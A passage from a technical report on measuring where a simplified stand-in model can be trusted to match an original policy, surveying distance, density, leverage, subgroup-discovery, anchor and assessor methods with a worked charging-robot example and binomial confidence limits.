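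The *convex hull* of the data is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded state. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A state x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded states,

x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The hull excludes many odd combinations, but it can contain large areas without any data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of data that lie on a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle.

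Another approach measures how far a state is from the centre of the data, allowing for the way the variables move together. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, applied to states instead of errors:

D(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Here x̄ is the mean recorded state and S is the table of variances and covariances. Suppose the charging robot's log contains five states, written as (distance, battery): (10, 70), (30, 80), (50, 50), (70, 20) and (90, 30). The battery tends to be lower when the robot is further out. The mean is (50, 50), the variances are 1,000 and 650, and the covariance is −700. Two new states, (20, 75) and (80, 75), both lie within the recorded ranges and are both 39 from the mean in a straight line. But D is 1.0 for the first and 14.1 for the second, because a nearly full battery far from the charger doesn't fit the pattern. None of the recorded states has a D above 2.

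*Leverage* is a close relative from linear regression,

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x,

where each row of X is a recorded state with an extra 1 for the constant term. It equals 1/n + D/(n − 1), so the two new states have leverages of 0.45 and 3.73. Ash and colleagues mention two usual limits. One is the highest leverage in the data, which is 0.7 here, and the other is two or three times the average, which gives 1.2 or 1.8. The impossible patient had a leverage of 8.62, when no patient in the training data exceeded 0.18.

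Both measures summarise the data by a single ellipse, so if the recorded states form a ring, its empty centre gets D = 0, the best possible score. Both also need more recorded states than variables, because otherwise S has no inverse. Ash and colleagues avoid this problem by shrinking the estimated covariances towards zero, but in their simulations with 100 variables, the adjusted measure still missed many extrapolated points when data were scarce.

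The distance to the nearest recorded state, or the average distance to the nearest few, does reveal empty areas. For the robot's two new states, the distances to the nearest record are 11 and 39. These distances depend on the units. Recording distance in centimetres instead of metres would make the battery irrelevant, so analysts usually rescale the variables first. Using only the nearest record also makes the area around a single stray record look familiar.

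*Kernel density estimation* (KDE) takes account of how much data is nearby. It places a small bump on every recorded state and adds the bumps up, and the height of the sum at x is the density there. Schultz and colleagues turn the density into a score:

dissimilarity(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / (highest KDE at any recorded state).

If ten recorded states are at one spot and an eleventh is alone elsewhere, a new state beside the lone one has a nearest-neighbour distance close to zero but a dissimilarity of 0.9. The dissimilarity depends on the width of the bumps, which the analyst must choose. Schultz and colleagues use bumps that end at a fixed distance, so every state farther than that from all the data scores exactly 1, however far away it is.

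### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use models called QSARs (quantitative structure-activity relationships) to predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. A model's *applicability domain* is the set of molecules for which it is reliable. According to a standard definition of this domain, quoted in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding*, a model should ideally predict "by interpolation not extrapolation".

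Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company may submit a model's result instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain. The other conditions, listed in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, concern the model's validity, its adequacy for the purpose and its documentation. The OECD also requires a defined domain, because these models can handle only certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action. Mechanisms are the hardest of these to deal with, since two molecules with similar descriptors can act on the body in different ways. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) also has assessors judge each prediction individually, because a valid model can still give an invalid result. Assessors therefore consider whether a prediction is reliable separately from whether the substance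 is in the domain.

Modellers have not agreed on one way to draw the boundary. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026) combines the range check with a leverage limit of 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training compounds. With 5 descriptors and 60 compounds, the limit would be 0.3. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* found that the convex hull and density methods excluded the most compounds. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, about 37%.

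### How well the measures track error

Schultz and colleagues tested whether low density goes with large errors. They trained four kinds of model on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. To produce unfamiliar test cases, they grouped the data into clusters and left whole clusters out of training. They counted a prediction as good if its error was below the average error of a baseline that always predicts the mean. They then looked for the dissimilarity cutoff that best separated good predictions from bad ones, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines *precision*, the share of accepted predictions that are good, with *recall*, the share of good predictions that the cutoff accepts.

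Errors generally grew with dissimilarity, and F1 exceeded 0.7 for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. These scores overstate how useful the density was. In 7 of the 20, the best cutoff accepted nearly every prediction, so the density contributed nothing. For one model of superconductors, 62% of the predictions were good, so accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.77.

The results were much stronger for groups of predictions. When Schultz and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten groups by dissimilarity and used each group's overall error, the best cutoff separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 cases. They caution that a cutoff tuned on ten groups can overfit. Still, it makes sense that density tracks average error better than individual errors, because individual errors are partly due to chance.

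Density was also a poor guide to very small errors. On the synthetic data, precision fell from 0.93 to 0.19 when Schultz and colleagues made the tolerance a hundred times stricter. A certificate that allows hardly any errors would have the same problem.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared distance measures with measures of a model's uncertainty, using seven regression models and five public datasets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. For each measure, they sorted the test points from most to least trusted and computed the running average of the error. Their coverage score is the share of points they could accept before this average passed a fixed limit.

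| Measure | Average coverage | Lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions in an ensemble of the same model | 62% | 48% to 75% |
| Leverage | 48% | 27% to 68% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 46% | 30% to 72% |
| Average distance to the five nearest | 46% | 33% to 69% |
| Variance of a Gaussian process | 36% | 9% to 70% |
| Distance to the single nearest | 25% | 9% to 34% |
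| Angle to the nearest points | 23% | 5% to 62% |

The ensemble in the top row consists of copies of one model, each trained on a different random sample of the data. If the copies disagree about a point, the data do not determine the prediction there. An overseer could train twenty decision trees in the same way and check where they disagree. A Bayesian neural network, which has a range of values for each weight, had a still higher coverage score, 68%, when it supplied both the prediction and the uncertainty. But the coverage score also rises with the model's accuracy, so the difference may not come from the uncertainty measure alone.

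The wide ranges in the last column are a reason not to choose a measure by its average alone. Leverage, for example, was among the best measures for Californian house prices but among the weaker ones for the energy use of buildings. The test points were held out from the same datasets, so the comparison mostly tests how well the measures pick out familiar-looking points that a model gets wrong. It is much weaker evidence about how they perform on states from a new environment.

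### Far but right, close but wrong

The charging robot shows why none of these measures tells us the stand-in's error. The original charges when b < 20 + 0.3d and the stand-in when b < 35. Suppose nobody has tested either beyond d = 100. At a battery level of 60, both rules predict "carry on" for every distance up to 100, so the stand-in makes no errors there. At d = 150, the original's threshold is 65, so the robot heads for the charger, but the stand-in still predicts "carry on".

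Now take the state d = 150, b = 5. Like the previous state, it is 50 away from the nearest tested state, but here both rules result in charging. They would do so at any distance, because the original's threshold only rises. A distance check correctly flags both states, since nobody has evidence about either, but it doesn't show the overseer which prediction is wrong.

Errors also occur close to the data. At d = 40 and b = 36, both rules tell the robot to carry on. At b = 34, the stand-in predicts charging, but the original's threshold is 32, so the robot carries on. The two states are only 2 apart, so the second would count as familiar under any density estimate. When the set of actions is fixed, an arbitrarily small step across either model's decision boundary can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Closeness to the data would guarantee a correct prediction only with a known limit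 on how fast the original's scores can change.

Ensembles don't help with the far state. If you fit twenty stand-ins of the form "charge when b is below some constant", each to a different sample, their constants will all be near 35. They will all wrongly predict that the robot carries on at d = 150 and b = 60, because none of them takes d into account.

Whether a stand-in stays accurate outside its data depends partly on its form. A rule that could vary linearly with distance, fitted to states up to d = 100, would still be right at 150. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes this point about neural networks. Three small networks that fitted x² almost perfectly between −3 and 3 all departed from it immediately outside that interval. But a network built from straight-line pieces can follow a target made of straight-line pieces indefinitely far from the data, provided that every bend in the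 target lies inside the training region. The difficulty for an overseer is that data up to d = 100 can't rule out a bend in the policy at 120.

### States with many variables

With two variables, it is clear what "outside the data" means. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about a hundred variables, practically every new point lies outside the convex hull of the data. The paper starts from a theorem about points spread evenly in a k-dimensional ball. As k grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 if N is below 2^(k/2)/k, and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is about 670,000 points for k = 50, 11 trillion for k = 100, and 7 × 10²⁴ for k = 180, the dimension of the states in the Atari game Seaquest. An agent's states aren't spread evenly in a ball, so these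 figures only convey the scale.

Balestriero and colleagues show that real data can have this problem even when they lie on a surface with few dimensions, if that surface is curved. Even for points along a one-dimensional curve, the number of samples needed for their hull to contain a new point with a given probability grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested the internal features that a trained image network computes. When they used 10 of the 512 features, chosen at random, 90% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new images well, they conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance.

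Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that earlier work had tested for extrapolation in the wrong representation. He trained a second network to compress the 128 features in an image classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the features from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. *Over-parameterization* (2022), by contrast, reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

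For an overseer, the dispute over the word "extrapolation" matters less than Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes clearly better than hull membership did. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare the two predictors. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more error-prone, while images just outside it were usually classified correctly. The pattern held for most of his networks and distance measures, with some exceptions among the weakest classifiers. The convex hull is therefore a bad boundary for a region of trust in many dimensions, because it excludes almost everything and exclusion is a poor predictor of error.

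*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses another representation, in which two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights affect its outputs for them in similar ways. When a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those digits formed clean clusters in this space, while 5 to 9 were mixed together. Even the 7, which looks much like a 1, had no cluster of its own. Accuracy was higher when the test data were more similar to the training data in this space.

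Choosing a representation is harder for a stand-in than for an image classifier. The stand-in's own features leave out any variable it doesn't use. The rule "charge when b is below 35" uses only the battery, so in its feature space the distance between a state with d = 150 and b = 60 and one with d = 50 and b = 60 is zero. The original's features would include the variables that affect its actions, but computing them means running the original, which already gives the overseer the action. The raw state avoids both problems but may contain hundreds of irrelevant variables. Schultz and colleagues found that density worked somewhat better with 25 or 50 features than with several hundred, and they recommend selecting features first. For a policy, the selected features should be those that affect the original's action, which can be tested by changing one variable at a time and querying the original.

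### Learning to predict errors and failures

One can also try to predict the error directly with a second model, rather than infer it from distance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems*, for a fast model of a power cycle that circulates a helium-xenon mixture. They reserve a few test points beyond the range used to build the model, measure the model's error there, and fit a curve to these errors to estimate the error further out. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, the engineer should collect more data. This resembles Roy and Oberkampf's trend in model disagreement, except that Zhang and colleagues deliberately place some of the tests outside the original range.

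Averaged over all battery levels, the charging robot's stand-in is wrong 18% of the time at d = 110 and 21% at d = 120. A straight line through these two values correctly predicts 30% at d = 150. But if the robot's designers had trained it to stop and call for help beyond d = 130, we couldn't tell from the errors measured at 110 and 120. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for physical systems, where the estimate is credible only while the dominant behaviour stays the same.

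A learned predictor can also target the agent's failures instead of the stand-in's errors. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, built one for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their system, DreamTest, learns from the training log how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. Given a new starting situation, it generates several imaginary runs by predicting the agent's action, then the next state, and so on. At each step it also predicts the probability that the run ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. The score for one imaginary run is

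score = Σₜ P(run ends at step t) × (predicted failure at step t),

and DreamTest averages this over the runs. Neither the agent nor the simulator has to run.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on a program that parks a car, a simulated humanoid that must stay upright, and a simulated car that drives by camera (DonkeyCar). They compared it with five simpler models that predict failure from the starting situation alone, using five test sets that differ from the training data. The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if situations are ranked perfectly and equals the failure rate if they are ranked at random. The second score, AUROC, is the probability that a failing situation scores higher than a passing one, so 0.5 is chance.

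| Shifted test set | AUPRC | Best simpler model's AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: slots absent from training | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking: starting positions beyond the usual range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid: 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid: 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| DonkeyCar: 20% most winding roads | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

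DreamTest had the highest AUPRC on all five shifted sets, though its lead over the best simpler model was within the noise for the unseen parking slots and the 5% humanoid set. It ranked situations less well on every shifted set than on familiar situations, where its AUROC was 0.82 for parking, 0.80 for the humanoid and 0.83 for DonkeyCar. For the unseen slots, its ranking was only slightly better than chance. Its AUPRC for the humanoid and DonkeyCar was higher on the shifted sets, probably because failures are more common there, which raises the score even for a random ranking.

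The scores are good enough for deciding what to test. When Xu and colleagues combined ten copies of DreamTest with a search program and ran the 50 situations it proposed, the best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar. Random testing found fewer than one for parking. But Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank situations. The scores aren't calibrated probabilities, partly because the model was shown extra failures during training, so a low score can't justify a certificate.

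Xu and colleagues also found a source of error that no similarity check can detect. A training log records what the agent did while it was still learning. When they reran the logged situations with the final agent, the outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% for DonkeyCar. Some of this may be chance, as outcomes can vary between runs. Even the 2.0% is serious, because failures in parking are rare, and 71 of the 132 recorded failures turned into passes. A stand-in fitted to such a log partly predicts what earlier versions of the agent would do. The logged situations are at distance zero from the data, so every check described here would pass them, and only new queries to the final agent can reveal the outdated labels.

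## Finding a region of low error and checking it on fresh states

An overseer who can query the original policy can check directly where the simplified model is wrong, instead of guessing from how unfamiliar a state looks. The overseer can compare the two on a large sample of states, mark the disagreements, and have a program search for a simple description of the states where disagreements are rare. Computer scientists call a search for describable groups with unusual outcomes *subgroup discovery*. The simplified model usually looks more accurate on the data used to find the region than it is across the region as a whole, so the overseer then has to test it on fresh states from that region.

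### Searching for a rule

Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, used subgroup discovery to find out where models of materials are accurate. Each of their regions is a *conjunction*, a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition sets an upper or lower limit on one variable. For the charging robot, "b at least 50 and d at most 30" would be such a rule. They score a region by its *impact*:

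impact = coverage × (average error over all states − average error inside the region).

Without the first factor, the search would return tiny regions with no errors. Sutton and colleagues also expect the error measured in a large region to be closer to its error on new data.

The number of possible rules grows too quickly with the number of variables for the program to try them all. It uses *branch and bound*, which starts from short rules and adds one condition at a time. Adding a condition can only remove states from a rule's region, so at best a refinement would keep every state whose error is below the overall average and drop the rest. If even that would score less than the best rule found so far, the program discards the rule and all its refinements.

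In a sample of 1,000 states spread evenly over the robot's square, the simplified model is wrong on 75. The rule "b at least 50" selects 500 states with no errors and scores 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375. The rule "d at most 40" selects 400 states, and the model is wrong on 36 of them. Its best possible refinement would keep only the other 364 and score 0.364 × 0.075 = 0.027. This is below 0.0375, so the program can skip every rule that contains "d at most 40".

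### Three models of the same materials

Sutton and colleagues tried the method on 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, which are candidates for transparent electrical conductors. Three models predicted each compound's formation energy, a measure of its stability. To describe a crystal, MBTR uses histograms of the distances between atoms, SOAP uses the density of atoms around each atom, and the n-gram model uses chains of bonded atoms. All three had nearly the same average error. An error above 24.9 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per metal atom counts as large here because it exceeds half the average energy gap between a compound's two most stable structures.

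The models learned from 2,400 compounds, which left 600 for testing. Each search used 500 of those 600 to find a rule and the other 100 to measure its error and coverage. Sutton and colleagues ran six searches, holding out a different 100 each time, and kept the rule that most searches returned.

| Model | Average error, everywhere | Average error, in region | Coverage | Large errors, everywhere | Large errors, in region |
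|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 7.6 | 44% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 11.7 | 78% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 10.2 | 52% | 16.2% | 10.8% |

A crystal is in the MBTR region if its repeating block has at least 50 atoms, the angle between the block's two longest sides is at most 98.83°, and its aluminium and oxygen atoms are on average at most 2.06 ångströms apart. These figures imply that about 21% of the model's errors outside the region are large, so the overall 12.8% is not a good estimate for crystals inside or outside it.

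The 1.7% is based on few compounds. Four of the six searches found the rule, and about 44 of the 100 held-out compounds fell inside it each time, so the figure represents roughly three large errors in 176. The true share could easily be 4%. The held-out compounds also weren't entirely fresh, because each one helped to find the rule in other searches. The improvement over 12.8% is still convincingly large, but a certificate would need new compounds.

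A fourth model, which used only each compound's composition, had an average error of 65.5 overall and 60.2 in its best region. The search always returns a region, so an overseer has to check that the error there is low.

The rules can also help explain a model's errors. SOAP's region excludes crystals whose longest side is more than 3.87 times their shortest. SOAP includes only what lies within 10 ångströms of each atom, and Sutton and colleagues suspected that this radius was too short for elongated crystals. When they extended it to 30 ångströms, longer than any side in the data, the limit on the ratio of sides disappeared from the rule. They could see this because they wrote the rules in terms of simple geometry instead of the hundreds of numbers that each model takes as input. An overseer can likewise describe the charging robot's region partly by distance, even though the stand-in doesn't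 use distance.

One can also refit a model on only the data in its region. Refitting reduced the average error by 1.5 for MBTR and 1.0 for SOAP but raised it by 0.1 for the n-gram model, because data from outside a region can still improve predictions inside it.

### Why the best score can include errors

Neither the charging robot's original policy nor the stand-in ever charges at a battery level of 50 or more. The rule "b at least 50" therefore has no disagreement, covers half the square and scores 0.0375, as above. Lowering the limit to 47.75 raises coverage to 52.25% but adds a small corner beyond d = 92.5 where the two policies disagree, which is 0.16% of the region. The score rises to 0.5225 × (0.075 − 0.00161) = 0.0383, so the search returns this larger region instead of the one with no disagreement.

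Multiplying out the formula shows why:

impact = coverage × overall error − share of all states that are both in the region and wrong.

Adding a strip of states raises the score whenever the strip's error rate is below the stand-in's overall error rate. The best limit is therefore b = 47.75, where 7.5% of the distances give a wrong prediction, equal to the overall rate. The drawback is that the worse a stand-in is overall, the more errors its best region can contain. If it were wrong in 30% of all states, adding a strip with 25% errors would still raise the score.

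A chemist screening thousands of compounds can sensibly accept a few errors in exchange for more coverage, but an overseer who needs an error-free region has to change the score. Sutton and colleagues suggest raising one factor to a power to adjust the balance. If we use the square root of coverage, the robot's best limit moves to 48.87 and the error rate falls to 0.04%. But no positive power of coverage moves the limit to 50, because extending the region slightly below 50 adds coverage and almost no errors.

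It is better to cap the error rate and look for the largest region that stays within the cap. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this approach for classifiers that may decline to answer, along with the reverse, which fixes a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest error. With a cap of zero, the largest region of the form "b at least some limit" is "b at least 50". With a cap of 1%, it is "b at least 44.2", which covers 56% of the square.

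Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, instead give the user a series of increasingly strict regions. They trained a model to predict how well molecules dissolve in water 1,000 times, on different random parts of the data, and noted which molecules it predicted badly or inconsistently. They then ranked simple limits, such as "at most six rings", by how badly the model did on the molecules each one excluded. On 1,641 test molecules, the typical error fell from 1.04 with one limit to 0.90 with all 21, which excluded 10.6% of the molecules. Excluding the same number at random did not change the error. Six of the 21 limits excluded no further test molecules, so the test gives no evidence for them.

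### Regions that need more than one rule

The robot and its stand-in both charge at any distance when the battery level is below 20. Together with "b at least 50", this gives a region that covers 70% of the square with no disagreements. A single conjunction can't describe both parts without including the band between them, where the two disagree on a quarter of the states.

Rules that include distance can recover some of the band. The model and the policy also agree whenever b is at least 35 and d is at most 50, and whenever b is below 35 and d is at least 50. Adding these two rules raises coverage to 85%. Half the predictions in the remaining 15% of the square are wrong.

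*Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that the space divides into finitely many pieces and that the outcome has the same distribution throughout each piece. For any minimum coverage, the goal is to find the region whose outcomes differ most from those of the whole population. The paper shows that some best region consists of whole pieces plus at most part of one more. Describing it usually takes several rules joined by "or", so a method that returns a single conjunction will generally miss it.

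The practical method fits a tree to the data, treats its leaves as the pieces, and adds leaves one at a time. It had the best average rank across 19 datasets. An overseer could fit such a tree to the disagreements and add the leaves with the lowest error rates first. This order matters because a region with unusually many errors also differs from the population.

Yang and colleagues also object to scores that multiply by coverage, because this scales up the noise in an estimate along with the estimate. They simulated a genuinely unusual group that made up 8% of a population and a spurious one, a random sample, that made up 15%. With 30 observations from the genuine group, the weighted score ranked the spurious group higher more than a fifth of the time. The impact score is probably less vulnerable, because an average error is as likely to come out too low as too high, whereas Yang and colleagues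 measure how far two distributions differ, which small samples tend to exaggerate. Even so, a search over many regions will favour those whose measured error is low by chance.

The search can also look for places where a simple model does badly. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, compared a logistic regression with more complex boosted trees at predicting whether people have high incomes. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725, the regression was wrong 20% of the time and the trees 3%, so the two models must disagree about at least 17% of these people. But comparing error rates can miss disagreements. If two models are each wrong about a different 10% of people, they have equal error rates but disagree about 20% of people. To assess a stand-in, the program should therefore search for disagreement directly.

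### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the overseer has settled on a region and draws n fresh states from it, independently and from the distribution that the certificate names. If the true rate of disagreement in the region is p, then

P(no disagreement in n draws) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the simplified model's error rate in the region is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, and it is smaller for any larger p. So if an overseer certifies "below 1%" only after 300 clean draws, they will certify the claim less than 5% of the time when it is false, which is what 95% confidence requires. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

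If k of the n draws disagree, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer disagreements would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The solution is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. It holds for any sample size and doesn't depend on how either model works, so it applies to both decision trees and huge networks. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to report such limits routinely for classifiers.

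| Disagreements found | 95% upper limit after 300 draws | Draws needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

The limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. The region "b at least 47.75" contains errors, yet a sample of 300 draws from it includes none of them 62% of the time. The overseer would need about 1,850 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a sample of that size could still miss errors confined to a smaller corner. To rule out errors entirely, the overseer has to test every state in the region, if there are few enough, or prove that it contains none.

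Both conditions on the draws matter in practice. Successive states in a run resemble each other, so 300 steps are not 300 independent draws. If the overseer takes 30 steps from each of ten runs, and the stand-in is either right throughout a run or wrong throughout it, the sample counts as only ten independent draws and the limit is 26%. Taking one random state from each of 300 runs avoids this problem.

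The certificate depends on the distribution of states the robot encounters. The simplified model is wrong half the time in the corner where d is above 92.5 and b is between 47.75 and 50, so the certificate would no longer hold if a work schedule kept the robot there. Basic conformal prediction, which puts error bars on individual predictions, also depends on the distribution staying the same.

### Correcting for the search

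Suppose a search tests 100 regions, each with a true error rate of 1% and each on its own 300 states. Every region has a 4.9% chance of showing no errors, so about five will show none, and the search will return one of those. The overseer then reports an error rate "below 1%" for a region where the true rate is 1%.

The simplest correction is to calculate each of the m limits with 0.05/m in place of 0.05. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, and this is true even if the regions overlap or share data. The number of clean draws needed becomes

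n = ln(m / 0.05) / (−ln(1 − p)).

For a limit of 1%, this requires 299 draws for one region, 757 for a hundred and 1,673 for a million. The number of draws grows slowly because n depends only on the logarithm of m. But m must include every region the search could have returned, even those that branch and bound skipped. If the robot's rules use whole-number limits, each variable has 5,050 possible intervals, which gives about 25 million rectangles, so a region needs about 2,000 clean states. With 5,050 intervals for each of the 14 observations of Farooq and Iqbal's drones, a region needs about 12,200.

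With fresh states the overseer tests only one region, so 299 states are enough. If the region fails and the overseer removes the part with the errors, passing a second test on the same states is very little evidence that the smaller region is reliable. Each new attempt needs new states, and all the attempts together must share the 5% chance of wrongly certifying a region. When queries are easy to run, there is little reason to reuse a sample.

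*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies the correction to a search for a confidence cutoff above which a classifier's error rate is below a target. The method ranks examples by the classifier's confidence and repeatedly halves the range of possible cutoffs, so with 10,000 examples it tries only 14. It computes an exact binomial limit on the error rate for each cutoff at 0.05/14. A region with no observed errors then needs 561 examples for a limit of 1%.

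For the charging robot's stand-in, the distance between the battery level and 35 is a natural measure of confidence. Accepting only states where this distance is more than 15 gives "b below 20 or above 50", so a single cutoff finds the region that took two rules before. This works because the original's threshold is always within 15 of the stand-in's, but other stand-ins can be wrong even where their measured confidence is high.

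### Anchors: rules around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, start from a single input x and the model's output f(x). An *anchor* is a rule that x satisfies and that nearly always goes with the same output:

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule) ≥ τ.

The inputs z are random variations on x, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 95%. Since they can only estimate precision by sampling, they require it to reach τ with a stated confidence. Among the rules that pass, they look for the one with the largest coverage, which is the capped search that suits an overseer.

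The program builds rules one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It queries the model during the search, mostly to compare candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart.

An anchor needs no separate stand-in, because the rule itself makes the prediction. Suppose the charging robot's anchors may mention only the battery. For a well-charged robot, the anchor is "if b is at least 36.2, the robot carries on", which covers 64% of the square. For a robot low on battery, it is "if b is below 29.4, the robot charges", which covers another 29%. Together they act as a stand-in that makes no prediction when b is between 29.4 and 36.2. Each anchor makes the full 5% of errors it is allowed, and the errors again cluster. For example, at d = 90 and b = 40, the first anchor predicts that the robot will carry on, but it heads for its charger.

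Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three kinds of model and three datasets, about incomes, loans and reoffending. Average precision on unseen cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and a single anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases. Of the nine combinations of model and dataset, only the two with the lowest coverage missed the 95% precision target, possibly because rules that narrow leave few distinct examples to sample from. For one model on the reoffending data, the average anchor covered only 4.8% of cases, but ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

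They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, with the option of saying "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students answered in 43% of cases and were always right. After seeing one linear explanation, which gives a weight to each feature, they answered in 89% of cases, and 68% of those answers were right. With two explanations, accuracy on the income data was similar (87% for anchors, 90% for linear explanations), but on the reoffending data it was 96% for anchors and 73% for linear explanations. The study was small, but it suggests that people can tell when a clearly stated region applies, which they must be able to do for a region of trust to be useful to them.

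Anchors are least helpful near a decision boundary. One person in the income data was so close to the boundary that the anchor had to fix nine of the twelve attributes. An anchor's guarantee also depends on how the program varies the input. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted parts of one picture over another, which they admit is quite unrealistic, and random variations on an agent's state could be just as unlike the states it meets. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation to measure. An overseer would have to measure it separately.

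### Predictably valid regions for language models

Limits on a handful of variables don't suit a language model, whose input is text. People are also bad at guessing where such a model will fail. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Nicholas Carlini found that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. One can instead train a second model, an *assessor*, to read each prompt and estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly.

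*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The user rejects the prompts on which the assessor predicts that the language model will fail. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how the language model's accuracy on the remaining prompts changes as the user rejects more prompts. The *predictably valid region* at 0.8 is the largest share of prompts that the user can keep while the language model's accuracy on them is at least 80%.

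Suppose a language model answers seven of ten prompts correctly. The assessor ranks the prompts from most to least promising, and the model gets numbers 5, 8 and 10 wrong. Keeping the first seven gives an accuracy of 6/7, or 86%, and keeping more brings it below 80%, so the region at a required accuracy of 0.8 is 70% of the prompts. At 0.9 it is only 40%, because including the fifth prompt lowers the accuracy to 80%. A less accurate language model can have a larger region than a better one if its failures are easier to predict.

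Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairs, each combining one of 41 language models with a simple assessor that works from numerical summaries of the prompt's text. The assessors learned from one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and predicted the models' success on another. The best pairs had large regions at a threshold of 0.8, much smaller ones at 0.9, and almost none above 0.95. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the threshold.

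The regions were even smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks the assessors hadn't seen in training, and different pairs did best. An overseer who picks an assessor by its results on familiar prompts may therefore pick the wrong one for new prompts.

Better assessors might do much better than these baselines. The size of the region also depends on the language model. If a model answers 85% of all prompts correctly, its region covers 100% of prompts at a threshold of 0.8, even if its assessor guesses at random. As language models improve, the size of the region will therefore reflect how predictable they are only at strict thresholds.

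To apply this approach to a stand-in, the overseer would train the assessor to predict whether the stand-in matches the original. The assessor's cutoff then defines the region of trust. Anyone can check whether a state is in the region without querying the original, but the region isn't a readable rule. The overseer would also have to add a confidence limit, because a predictably valid region is the largest one that happens to pass on the test prompts. In the ten-prompt example, one error in seven kept prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 52% on the error rate, before any correction for choosing the cutoff on the same prompts.

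## Error bars on single predictions and guarantees when the states change

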